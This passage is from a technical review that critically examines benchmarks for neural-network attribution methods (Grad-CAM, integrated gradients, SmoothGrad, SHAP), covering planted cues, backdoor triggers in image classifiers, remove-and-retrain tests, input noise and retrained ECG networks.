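| 0.7 | 70% | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |
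| 0.9 | 90% | 0.8% |

When r = 0.5, the labels are random, so high accuracy makes it almost certain that the network uses the cue. High accuracy no longer shows this when r = 1, because a network could in principle reach 100% without the cue.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and one of five cues: a watermark, a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours or a stripe of noise. About 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, they measured the share of the map's total absolute score that fell inside the region the cue could affect. They counted this region in unmarked images too, because a missing watermark is also evidence. The share should be close to 100%, while a random map's share would match the fraction of the image that the region covers.

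None of the five methods came close consistently. SHAP did best, in a version that averages IG-like maps over many baselines from the data. On average, it put 69% of its score inside regions that covered 40% of the image. The others were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which switches patches of the image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results. Zhou and colleagues note that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM in their network, so the result applies to both. They did not test standard IG.

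They also examined networks at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises, a network must rely more on the cue, so the share inside the region should grow. It grew consistently only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. CAM therefore did not track reliance on a cue here, although it had done so on molecules.

The expected share of 100% may be too strict for some cues. If the centre of a photograph is dark, either the experimenter darkened it or the whole scene is dark, and the surroundings help to tell which. A good network could therefore compare the centre with the surroundings, even though the surroundings alone carry no information about the label. This objection hardly applies to a watermark, because it is recognisable by itself.

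When r is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the cue, and the right division between them depends on a convention. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values, which rest on the same averaging over orders as the Shapley–Shubik rule. Take r = 0.7 and a network with perfect accuracy. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.7 with the bird alone, and 1 with the cue, whether or not the bird is available. If the bird alone gives the full 0.7, the contributions are

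cue: ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.4

bird: ½ · [(0.7 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.1

so the cue should get 80% of the total, or more if the network makes less use of the bird. SHAP followed this prediction for watermarks but not for other cues, even though its design approximates Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention, a mechanism that weights the words before combining them, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention, so someone reading the weights would not have suspected that the network relied on them.

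### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues found that their trained network ignored some of its intended features, and they object that the same could happen with a dataset like Zhou and colleagues'. The accuracy ceiling answers part of this objection because it proves that the network uses something in the marked region, but it doesn't establish which pixels. For example, a network could recognise a watermark from one letter. Zhou and colleagues measure only the total score inside the region, so their test would not penalise a map that marked just that letter.

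Zhang and colleagues set the weights of some networks by hand. One of these networks detects certain colours in an image, counts the pixels of each and names the most common one. Its output depends on every pixel in the coloured patches and on none in the background. Zhang and colleagues scored the attribution maps by F1, which combines precision (the share of the map's score that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the map covers them), and set the pass mark at 0.5.

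IG failed with a black baseline, the usual default, but passed when the baseline was the background colour, a very dark grey. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users need to find the right baseline. But part of this pass would occur even in an untrained network, because IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline.

Grad-CAM passed the test for pixels that count in favour of a class, after the team blurred the known answer to allow for its coarse maps. DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLift, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong.

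Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not fully resemble trained ones. Hand-set weights, like label noise, cannot show how maps change as a network learns.

### The same images with different labels

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) changed what a network relies on by changing the labels and keeping the images the same. They pasted ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

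The scene network did not rely on the objects, since its accuracy was 94.0% with them and 95.5% without them. The object network relied on the objects and not the scenes. Its accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1% when grey replaced the scenes, and fell to 9.7%, about chance, when the objects were missing.

Zhou and colleagues criticise this work because such altered images may be unlike anything in training. However, their own ceiling argument shows that the object network in the first pair uses the objects. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene does not help to predict the object. A network that ignored the objects could expect only 10% accuracy, and the object network reached 91.1%.

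Yang and Kim rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, averaged the scores over the object's pixels and compared the averages between the two networks. The difference was largest for TCAV, a non-attribution method that measures how a network responds to a concept the user defines with example images. Grad-CAM was a close second, and SmoothGrad did better than the rest, including IG.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring how much a network relies on the cue. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes have the dog, the less it helps to identify any of them. Grad-CAM's score for the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy when the dog was missing. The scores from IG and the other attribution methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation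 showed the dog's outline throughout.

This is good evidence for Grad-CAM, but the networks fell mostly into two groups instead of varying gradually in how much they relied on the dog. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points with the dog in one to six classes, but by at most 2 points with it in seven or more. A high correlation over these ten networks therefore mostly shows that Grad-CAM can tell the two groups apart.

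Yang and Kim also constructed dog-shaped patches that left a network's output almost unchanged. Most methods, including IG, still gave the patch area much higher scores in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input caused IG's result, since the patch is highly visible.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a cue that an attacker might plant in the training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a wrong label. The trained network then works normally except on images that contain the trigger, which it assigns to the attacker's class.

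In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used backdoors to compare nine attribution methods on photographs and traffic signs. For each image with a trigger, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in the attribution map with the same pixels from the clean image. If those pixels cover the trigger, the prediction should return to the correct class. This avoids a common problem with removal tests, because the replacement pixels come from a real version of the same image. They also measured how much of the trigger the highest-scoring pixels covered.

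Methods based on gradients and on integration, such as IG, generally beat those based on CAM, which reverses the ranking from Yang and Kim. The size of the target probably explains the difference. Yang and Kim averaged over objects that took up a third to a half of the picture, so a coarse map could do well. In the backdoor benchmark, methods score well by finding individual pixels, which a Grad-CAM map cannot resolve. Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail, did considerably better.

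Gradient methods did better with absolute scores, and CAM methods did better when they explained predicted probabilities rather than raw class scores. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for each family using results on the same benchmark, so the methods may do worse with the default settings in ordinary software. More visible triggers were not easier to locate, and the share of training images with a trigger made little difference.

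### Cues that the user does not know about

In all these experiments, the person who judges the map knows where to look, but a developer in a hospital usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the cue is unknown, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (ICLR 2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, always tied to one class.

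To check whether a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the class paired with the cue, and counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they called the network "spurious". If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they called it "normal".

They then compared maps by SSIM in three ways:

- With a known cue, they compared the spurious network's maps of images that contained the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. High similarity is good.
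- With an unknown cue, they compared maps of ordinary images from the spurious and normal networks. High similarity means that the maps would not alert anyone.
- For false alarms, they compared the normal network's maps of images that contained the cue with the spurious network's maps and with the ideal map. High similarity means that the maps would raise suspicion about a sound network.

The first comparison looks encouraging for the hospital tag, until we set it against the false alarms. The table gives the similarity to a map that marks only the tag:

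| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

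Integrated gradients separated the two bone-age networks by 0.21 but the two dog-breed networks by only 0.02. The dog-breed network that ignored the tag produced gradient maps closer to the ideal map than the network that used the tag did. So a heatmap that highlights a tag is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

For blurred backgrounds, all the methods performed poorly on every measure, even when the cue was known. A map marks places in an image, not properties such as blur, so if it highlights the background, the network might be using the blur, the grass or the outline of the dog.

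The evidence on unknown cues is harder to interpret. For ordinary bone-age images, maps from the spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But two sound networks can also produce quite different maps, as Sigut and colleagues found for glaucoma. Without a comparison between two normal networks, we can't tell whether the planted cue caused the weak similarity.

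The paper also includes a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the team's 2020 study. Some had been warned about possible false cues. For the spurious network, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The difference was statistically significant only for those who had not been. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Only participants who had been warned and were also given TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

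Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their own test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a perfect 1 on the measure for known cues. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the SSIM of two random images at less than 0.00023. SSIM depends on the assumed range of pixel values. This might explain the discrepancy, and it means that scores from different studies are not comparable.

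Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a second network, which predicted from a single map whether the explained network used the cue. They trained it on the maps of 140 networks and tested it on the maps of 60 new ones. Its accuracy was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, against 50% for chance. For images that belonged to the cue's class but did not contain the cue, its accuracy was 84% to 90%. The maps therefore contain traces of an unseen cue, though Cardozo and colleagues note that people often cannot see these traces.

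This does not yet help a developer who has no idea what the cue might be, because the second network learned from examples of networks known to use the same cue. Only someone who already suspects that cue can produce such examples.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their attribution method reveals it. This is worth doing because it can expose an unsuitable method before anyone relies on it, and because label noise alone cannot establish which features a network uses. But a method that reveals a watermark may still miss blur, and developers can only plant the cues they think of.

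## Experiments that add noise to the inputs

Besides planting useful cues in the training data, an experimenter can add something useless, such as random numbers or a patch of static, or blank out part of each picture. How the attribution map should change depends on which inputs the experimenter alters.

A large change in an attribution map can count for a method when noise is added to the training inputs, but against it when noise is added only to a test input. If the training images are noisy, a network that has to find a small object may learn less about the object or learn accidental patterns in the noise, and a faithful map should reflect this. Noise in a test input doesn't change the model's weights. If that noise is mild and the prediction stays the same, the model probably still relies on the same parts of the input, so the map should stay roughly the same too.

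### Irrelevant features in the training data

*ChaosMining* (2024) is a benchmark of artificial tasks in which most of the input is irrelevant. In its simplest tasks, a network learns one of 15 formulas from 10,000 examples. The network's inputs are the one to ten numbers that the formula uses, mixed with 100 random numbers that have no effect. The benchmark compares four methods: the gradient, IG, DeepLift and feature ablation, which sets one feature to zero and records how the output changes.

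If a formula uses k numbers, the score is the share of those numbers that rank among the top k features. A random ranking would score k/(100 + k) on average, which is 1% for one relevant number and 9% for ten.

Each experiment varied one setting, such as the number of irrelevant features, the label noise, the number of examples or the size of the network. For all four methods, attribution accuracy was closely related to how well the network predicted new examples. The evidence is a series of curves, one for each setting.

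Part of this link would appear even if the maps did not get worse. Suppose a map gives the only relevant feature a score of 3 and each irrelevant feature the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. The relevant feature ranks first with probability 0.9973ⁿ, where n is the number of irrelevant features. This is 97% for 10 irrelevant features, 76% for 100 and 7% for 1,000. The experiments that varied label noise or the number of examples kept 100 irrelevant features throughout, so they avoid this problem and are better evidence for the link.

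The gradient was the best of the four methods at finding the relevant features, but IG was better at matching the exact attributions calculated from the formula. A small example suggests why the two results differ. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + 0.2x₂, where x₂ is irrelevant to the task, and the input is (0.05, 0.9). The gradient gives scores of 3 and 0.2, which correctly rank x₁ first. With a baseline of zero, IG gives 0.15 and 0.18. These are exactly the amounts that the two features add to this output, but they rank the irrelevant feature first.

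For images, *ChaosMining* uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It pastes each 32-pixel-wide photograph into a 224-pixel-wide background, so only 2% of the pixels matter. Networks and attribution methods both did better when the background was a photograph of flowers rather than random noise, and also when the small picture was always in the centre.

The gradient usually did best again, but feature ablation did better when the pictures were centred on flower backgrounds. This layout probably helped ablation, which blanked out 49 squares. If 49 squares tile an image of this size, each is 32 pixels wide, so the middle one covers the pasted picture exactly.

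*ChaosMining* supports a link between IG's accuracy and model quality, but the other three methods it tested showed the same link. The paper did not test CAM or Grad-CAM.

### Saliency on a patch of noise

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random values, 10 pixels wide, and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch covered about a tenth of each image, but test accuracy barely changed. The network's gradient maps nevertheless had nonzero scores in the patch.

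The team then added up the absolute scores inside the patch for several methods. The totals were lowest for DeepLift and the team's own method, Rectified Gradient. They were substantial for the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and IG.

Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. But a patch that is irrelevant to the task can still affect the network's output. In the comparison of methods, every training image had the same patch. Take a linear model

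f = w · x + v · p + b

where p is the patch and x is the rest of the image. Since p never changes during training, v · p is just another constant, like b. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts v only in the direction of p and leaves the rest of v at its random starting values. The gradient map of the patch is v, which correctly shows that the output would change if someone altered the patch.

This reading fits their own suggestion that maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. If so, the noise in the map accurately reflects the irrelevant features that the network lets through. A fairer test would use a new patch of noise for each image, because the changing values would disturb the output, and training would then tend to shrink v.

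### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used the attribution maps themselves to decide which pixels to damage. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, with the average colour.
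3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to mean that the map was better at finding the informative pixels. Without retraining, a network can fail on an altered image simply because it has never seen one like it. On ImageNet, a network classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced accuracy to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.5% with it.

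The team also ran the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after retraining with a tenth of the pixels left. Squared SmoothGrad squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

| Ranking of pixels | Lowest-ranked 10% left (ROAR) | Highest-ranked 10% left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
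| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The gradient, IG and guided backpropagation all do worse than a random ranking in the ROAR column, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad do far better. Hooker and colleagues accept these results and set the reverse test aside because it separates the methods poorly.

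The two columns together suggest another reading, based on the signs of the scores. For IG, the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels was more informative than a random tenth, as it should be, but so was the lowest-ranked tenth. IG scores can be negative, so the lowest-ranked pixels are those that count most strongly against the class, and they may well lie on the object too. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scores are never negative, so their lowest-ranked pixels are those with the least influence.

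Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this the "Sign issue" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), and show that even a pixel that supports a class can get a negative attribution score. Suppose two classes start with equal scores, and a pixel adds 1 to the score of class A and 2 to that of class B. The probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the pixel gets a negative attribution score for A, although it raised A's class score. The retrained network can use such leftover pixels to recognise the object.

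Ranking pixels by absolute score would fix this problem. Squaring the scores gives the same ranking, and when Hooker and colleagues did that, the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation did slightly better than random.

### Redundant features and blurred maps

Redundancy between features is harder to fix. Suppose two features, a and b, both match the label perfectly, and the original network uses only a. A correct map ranks a first. After ROAR removes a, the new network learns to use b and is still 100% accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. A map that marked both features would score better, although it would wrongly show the original network using b.

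Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features has been removed. They recommend removing different shares of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. In the example, though, a correct map gives b a score of zero, so b may be among the last features removed.

Cai and colleagues reverse the test and keep the highest-ranked features. In the example, keeping a preserves full accuracy, so the correct map passes. But a wrong map that marks only b would pass too, because a newly trained network can learn to use b. Their preferred version therefore keeps the original network and retrains only its last layer. A map that marks only b then fails if the earlier layers never passed b on. It is also about 100 times faster than full retraining, because it uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time.

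They pair this test with one that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, again retraining only the last layer. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, which should be about zero for a random ranking:

| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
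| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

IG now beats the gradient and SmoothGrad on every network except Swin-T, one of the five, a transformer that compares image patches with each other through attention. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel out along IG's straight path. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), IG gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the input raised the score on Swin-T to 30.1.

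These results are weaker support for IG than they look. Cai and colleagues expected IG to lead on theoretical grounds and take its lead as a sign that their test works, so using the same lead as evidence for IG would be circular. They also replace removed pixels with the baseline value that IG uses, which favours IG. Its largest lead is on MNIST, where a black baseline biases IG towards the digit's strokes whatever the network has learned. Cai and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

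Another objection is that accuracy after retraining depends on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo removed half of each bird photograph without using any attribution map. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the removed half consisted of randomly scattered pixels, but only 28.2% accurate when it was a single rectangle in a random place. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

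Blurring an attribution map produces larger gaps, which should improve its ROAR score. Song and colleagues found that it did in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map and cannot add information about the network, so a better ROAR score does not prove that a map is more faithful. For the unblurred maps, a measure of how finely the removed area is broken up explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

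This may also explain why VarGrad did well in ROAR but worse than random in the reverse test. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tend to remove whole objects. Removing a large area destroys a lot of information, but keeping only such an area preserves less of the picture than keeping scattered pixels.

The same bias favours Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by design. Hooker and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM, but two later papers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and in both it scored far above IG. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods and IG did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels in the order IG ranked them did not lower accuracy until 70% were gone. In that paper, Grad-CAM also did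 slightly better than the paper's own method. The paper attributes this lead to Grad-CAM's smooth maps, and smoothing the other method's maps closed the gap. Grad-CAM's advantage over IG in ROAR is therefore poor evidence that it describes networks more faithfully.

### Small changes to test inputs

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also tested how stable attribution accuracy is when a molecule changes slightly. They took 40 test molecules from each of four tasks and made ten small edits to each molecule, for 1,600 edits in total. The edits changed neither the predicted class nor the atoms that determine the label. For each edit, they measured how much the map's attribution AUROC changed.

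The average change was close to zero for every method, as it would be for random scores, because increases and decreases cancel out. The spread of the changes is more informative. For a molecule with six relevant atoms and 14 others, the change in the AUROC of random scores from one draw to the next has a standard deviation of about 0.20. CAM had the smallest spread, and the difference was statistically significant in 71.7% of the comparisons. With Graph Nets, the spread was large for every method, though smallest for CAM.

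A method that gave every atom the same score would have done even better, though its maps would be useless. Its AUROC would be 0.5 for every molecule, so the change would always be zero. Stability therefore counts in a method's favour only if its maps also change when the model's behaviour does. But a constant map is not always wrong. A linear model has the same slopes at every input, so its gradient map is also the same for every input.

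Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, built both requirements into one score. They applied everyday changes to photographs, such as flips, small rotations, blur and different contrast. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps of the original and the changed photograph in cases where the prediction stayed the same. (For a flip or rotation, they first turn the second map back.) Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM in cases where the prediction changed, either because of the change to the photograph or because an earlier training stage of the same network made the prediction. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

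COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A map that changes completely every time also gets 0.

A method can still score well above zero without responding to the predictions at all. Suppose two of its maps have an average SSIM of s whether or not the prediction changed. Then consistency is s, sensitivity is 1 − s, and

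COSE = 2s(1 − s)

which reaches 50% when s is 0.5. Scores up to 50% therefore do not prove that a method responds to what the network does.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets and eight kinds of network. Grad-CAM had the highest average score at 64.7%, ahead of IG at 61.3% and SmoothGrad at 57.9%. The score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, which can't exceed their ordinary mean, so the two must add up to at least 1.29 for Grad-CAM and 1.23 for IG. The SSIM between maps was therefore higher when the prediction stayed the same than when it changed, by an average of at least 0.29 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 for IG. This is reasonable evidence that both methods respond to changes in the prediction.

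Grad-CAM did not lead in every test. With ResNet50 on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, it scored 44.0%, compared with 60.1% for IG. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas hide the small details that distinguish similar species.

Daroya and colleagues also compared maps from successive stages of training with the finished network's map. As accuracy rose, Grad-CAM and LIME maps became more similar to the final map. They take this as a sign that Grad-CAM reflects changes in model performance. But the weights also approach their final values during training, so we would expect the maps to approach the final map even if they were poor explanations.

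### Corrupted medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested kinds of corruption that occur in practice in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They lowered the contrast of medical images, compressed them as JPEG files or added speckle noise, a grainy disturbance, and compared the attribution maps before and after. ResNet50 was 91% accurate on photographs of skin conditions before corruption, and the table gives its results afterwards. The distance in the table is the square root of the summed squared differences between two maps, so smaller is better.

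| Corruption | Accuracy | SSIM, Grad-CAM | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Distance, Grad-CAM | Distance, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 32.7 | 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

Grad-CAM is more stable than SmoothGrad when stability is measured by structural similarity (SSIM), but less stable when it is measured by distance. Repetto and colleagues conclude that users should consider several measures. Integrated Gradients (IG) was not among the four most stable methods on convolutional networks.

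The distance depends strongly on how much of the image a map highlights. If two maps of an image 224 pixels square each give a score of 1 to a quarter of the pixels, and 90% of those pixels are the same in both, the distance between the maps is 50. If two maps each highlight only 100 pixels and have none of them in common, the distance is 14. Finely detailed maps like those of SmoothGrad can therefore look stable by this measure even when they have little in common.

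Repetto and colleagues count every change in a map as a lack of robustness, but the JPEG and speckle results include many images the network no longer classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points under speckle noise, so the prediction changed for at least 18% of the images, and their maps should have changed too. Grad-CAM maps changed little when accuracy held steady and much more when it fell, and the other three convolutional networks showed the same pattern. SmoothGrad maps changed by about the same amount under all three corruptions, so a doctor could not have used them to tell the harmless corruption from the harmful ones.

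Three kinds of corruption are too few to establish that Grad-CAM tracks accuracy, especially since JPEG compression and speckle noise may alter the images more than lower contrast does. Reporting results separately for images whose predictions changed and those whose predictions didn't, as in COSE, would show how much of the change in the maps was justified.

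## Comparisons of models that nobody damaged

Researchers can deliberately make some networks much worse than others by shuffling labels, planting cues or adding noise to inputs. A developer choosing between ordinary models faces smaller differences in performance, which come from the models' design, training or chance.

Small differences between models are hard to detect in their attribution maps, even if maps do get better with performance on average. Suppose the attribution accuracy of otherwise identical networks varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If damage lowers one network's attribution accuracy by 0.30, the undamaged one will almost always have the more accurate maps. If the attribution accuracy of two ordinary networks differs by only 0.02 on average, the better network will have the more accurate maps about 61% of the time. The expected PARC over many such pairs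 is then 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22. We therefore need to know how much maps vary by chance to interpret comparisons of ordinary models.

### Ninety networks that read heart recordings

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity from several angles, called leads. They used 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients, each reduced to one typical heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten convolutional networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

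They then applied 12 attribution methods to the same recordings and calculated the Pearson correlation between the retrained copies' heatmaps. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest average, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, at 0.82. Grad-CAM's correlations varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. A hospital that retrained its network could therefore get equally good predictions with noticeably different heatmaps.

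Suppose each map is the sum of a part shared by all copies of the network and an unrelated part of its own. The correlation between two maps then equals the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part, which would be 82% for SmoothGrad and 29% for Guided Grad-CAM. But the shared part may reflect either what all the networks learned or the shape of the heartbeat itself.

In a separate test, Arends and colleagues replaced the learned weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random ones, layer by layer. The correlation with the original maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation. Some of SmoothGrad's high agreement between copies is therefore probably unrelated to what the networks learned.

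An accurate method can still produce low agreement. If two leads contain the same information, one copy of the network may use the first and another copy the second, so exact maps of the two copies would differ. Arends and colleagues cite the principle that networks with equivalent functions should get the same attributions, but it applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input, a much stronger condition than having similar AUROCs. But all 12 methods explained the same networks, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.82 must come from the methods.

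Another experiment tested whether the networks needed the parts that the maps marked. The team replaced the 1% of data points with the highest absolute scores, then the next 1%, and so on up to 30%. The new values were interpolated from neighbouring points, with some random noise added. The table shows the AUROC after 30% of the points had been replaced:

| Method used to choose the points | AUROC afterwards |
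|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLift SHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks still worked well without the points that Grad-CAM ranked highest. One likely reason is that a one-dimensional network usually mixes all the leads in its first layer. A Grad-CAM map from a late layer then gives every lead the same score at a given moment, so it cannot show which lead mattered.

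The added noise gives gradient maps an advantage, however. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, adding noise with standard deviation σ to a set S of points changes the output by a random amount with standard deviation

σ · √( Σ wᵢ² over the points in S )

This is largest for the points with the steepest slopes, which the plain gradient ranks first. Arends and colleagues also didn't include a random-attribution control, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM did better than a random choice of points.

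The study provides only indirect evidence on whether maps track performance. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure than AUROC when a diagnosis is uncommon, was 0.64 for sinus bradycardia (a slow but otherwise normal heartbeat) and more than 0.85 for the other eight diagnoses. Arends and colleagues saw similar attribution behaviour in tasks with higher and lower values, so the maps for the weaker networks were not noticeably worse, though comparing different diagnoses is a crude test.

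### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, examined disagreements between good models more closely, using tables of numbers instead of signals. One task was to predict Californian house prices from eight features, and the other was to predict red wine quality from eleven chemical measurements. They trained 85 models for each task and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine.

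For 50 test cases per task, they checked how often SHAP and LIME named different features as the most important for two of these models. In those cases, they changed the features slightly to see whether each model really was more sensitive to the feature named for it:

| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
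| Share of these supported by the models' behaviour | 24% | 28% | 34% | too few pairs |

A disagreement counted as supported only if the check succeeded for both models. If each check were a coin toss, both would succeed 25% of the time, so the observed rates are barely better than chance. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are often artefacts of the explanation method.

They also warn that similar LIME explanations don't necessarily mean the models work alike. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every pair, although the models came from two different families. That feature may really dominate, or LIME's simple linear approximation may hide differences between the models.

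The low rates of disagreement may not hold for neural networks. All 16 house-price models used boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and some differed only in their random seed. Because the models were chosen to have similar errors, the experiment cannot show whether better models have better explanations.

### Longer training can make maps worse

Networks also change during training, and their performance often levels off long before training ends. In their molecule experiments, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that attribution accuracy declined in later epochs (passes through the training data). The decline occurred even without overfitting, and its timing was unrelated to how well the networks predicted new molecules.

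Growing confidence is an obvious suspect, because networks tend to become more certain the longer they train. But it cannot explain the decline by itself for gradient times input. If p is the predicted probability and z is the raw score behind it, the slope for each part of the input is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1, but it is the same for every atom in a molecule. The atoms keep their order, so the shrinking factor does not affect attribution AUROC. Something else must have changed, such as how the network distributes evidence among neighbouring atoms.

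Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call the decline an anecdote and did not investigate it. They also observed that regularization, which restrains a network's weights to prevent overfitting, affected attribution accuracy on some tasks independently of predictive performance. If these observations hold more widely, a developer who picks the version of a network with the best test performance may not get the best maps. They would also complicate PARC, since networks trained for different lengths of time could differ in attribution accuracy for reasons unrelated to label noise.

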